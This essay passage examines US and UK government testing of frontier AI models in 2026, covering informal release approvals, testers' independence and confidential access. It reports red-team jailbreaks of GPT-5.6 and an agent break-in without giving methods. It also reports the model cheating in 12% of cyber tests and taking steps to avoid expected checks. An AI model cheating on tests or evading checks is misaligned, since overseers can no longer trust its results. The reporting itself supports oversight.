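OpenAI agreed and launched the model the next day for about 20 companies, although it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default. It argued that such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people who defend computer networks.

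CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the company a "green light" for the wider release on 9 July. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was also deciding which organisations could use future models from Anthropic and OpenAI before general release. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people, one of whom said the companies would need explicit approval for their partners. A White House official again said that any testing was voluntary and that the companies made the decisions.

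The companies' statements fit CNBC's account better than the official's. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' names with the government, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government gave feedback on them. Anthropic wrote that it had restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 after "the US government's approval".

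Both sides could still be right about the law. The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so OpenAI could legally have refused the request in June. But Anthropic had lost two models to an export-control order less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary process, and other critics thought they already did. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called it "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who said the US had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A company that the government treats unfairly under such a system has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

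In June and July 2026, the process worked much like approval for Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing was probably part of the process, because officials had told OpenAI that they supported a wide release unless the extra tests raised concerns. But the government published neither the results nor a standard for passing, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted.

It is harder to say what has happened since August, when the White House finished its secret testing framework. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that early that month lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies' confusion about the programme that gives trusted partners early access.

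Anthropic and OpenAI objected to the way the government intervened, but not to all government involvement. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a clear, fair and transparent procedure.

### Can testers be strict with companies they depend on?

AISI and CAISI need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, which gives them a reason to be lenient, because a company embarrassed by their results may not let them test its next model.

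AISI's record is better than this argument implies. It reported universal jailbreaks in every round of GPT-5.6 testing, and OpenAI published that finding in its system card. The head of AISI's red team publicly described progress against Fable 5's safeguards on the day Anthropic launched it. Both companies gave AISI access to versions of later models without cyber safeguards. AISI did miss several models in September, reportedly because of the White House rather than because it had offended the companies.

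This evidence has an important gap because the public sees only the criticism that testers publish. If a tester omitted or softened a finding to protect its access, outsiders would probably never know. A company can also limit what testers learn without influencing what they write, for example by giving them too little time with the final safeguards. AISI could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed GPT-5.5. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving AISI a few days with the finished version and publishing AISI's own statement of the result.

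A strict tester also has limited influence if the company can release the model anyway. The American and British agreements don't require a company to stop a release, whatever the tests find, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. The Fable 5 order shows that the US government can stop a model, but the government published no evidence of a danger that justified the order. A power to block releases would be more useful if officials had to explain their decisions and base them on test results.

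Companies can also use government testing to make themselves look responsible. When Anthropic defended Fable 5, it said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. It didn't break down the total, so readers can't tell how many hours the governments contributed. Anthropic later quoted CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards, but CAISI has not published a report that would let readers check it.

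The GPT-5.6 card is a better example of how to report outside tests. Besides the jailbreaks, OpenAI disclosed AISI's finding that the model tried to cheat in 12% of cyber test samples. It also reported that the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected. These findings gave readers reasons to be cautious, so AISI's involvement was more than an endorsement.

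### What does confidential testing achieve?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies share more with testers who keep it confidential, and so fix problems sooner. The 2025 reports support them. Anthropic gave the institutes unprotected models, details of how its safeguards worked and the scores its classifiers assigned to each message. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and switched off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. With ordinary user accounts, the testers would have found fewer problems and taken longer to find them.

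However, a company can give government testers confidential access and still tell the public what they found. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards, how quickly it had done so, and that more jailbreaks were likely, without publishing a usable method.

Private organisations have also had deep access. Four of them tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI let them see the monitoring program's reasoning and immediate decisions. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

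The argument that governments know things companies cannot is strongest for nuclear weapons, where Anthropic needed the NNSA's list of warning signs to build its classifier. The argument is weaker for the other fixes. CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent by combining expertise in ordinary computer security and AI, and a good private team could have both. Anthropic says the governments understand intelligence analysis and how attackers operate, but its published examples don't show that secret information led to any of the discoveries.

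Government testers may be worth having even where private ones are just as skilled. The British government funds AISI, so if a company stops working with AISI, AISI loses access to a model but not its income. A private tester that relies on AI companies for work could lose both.
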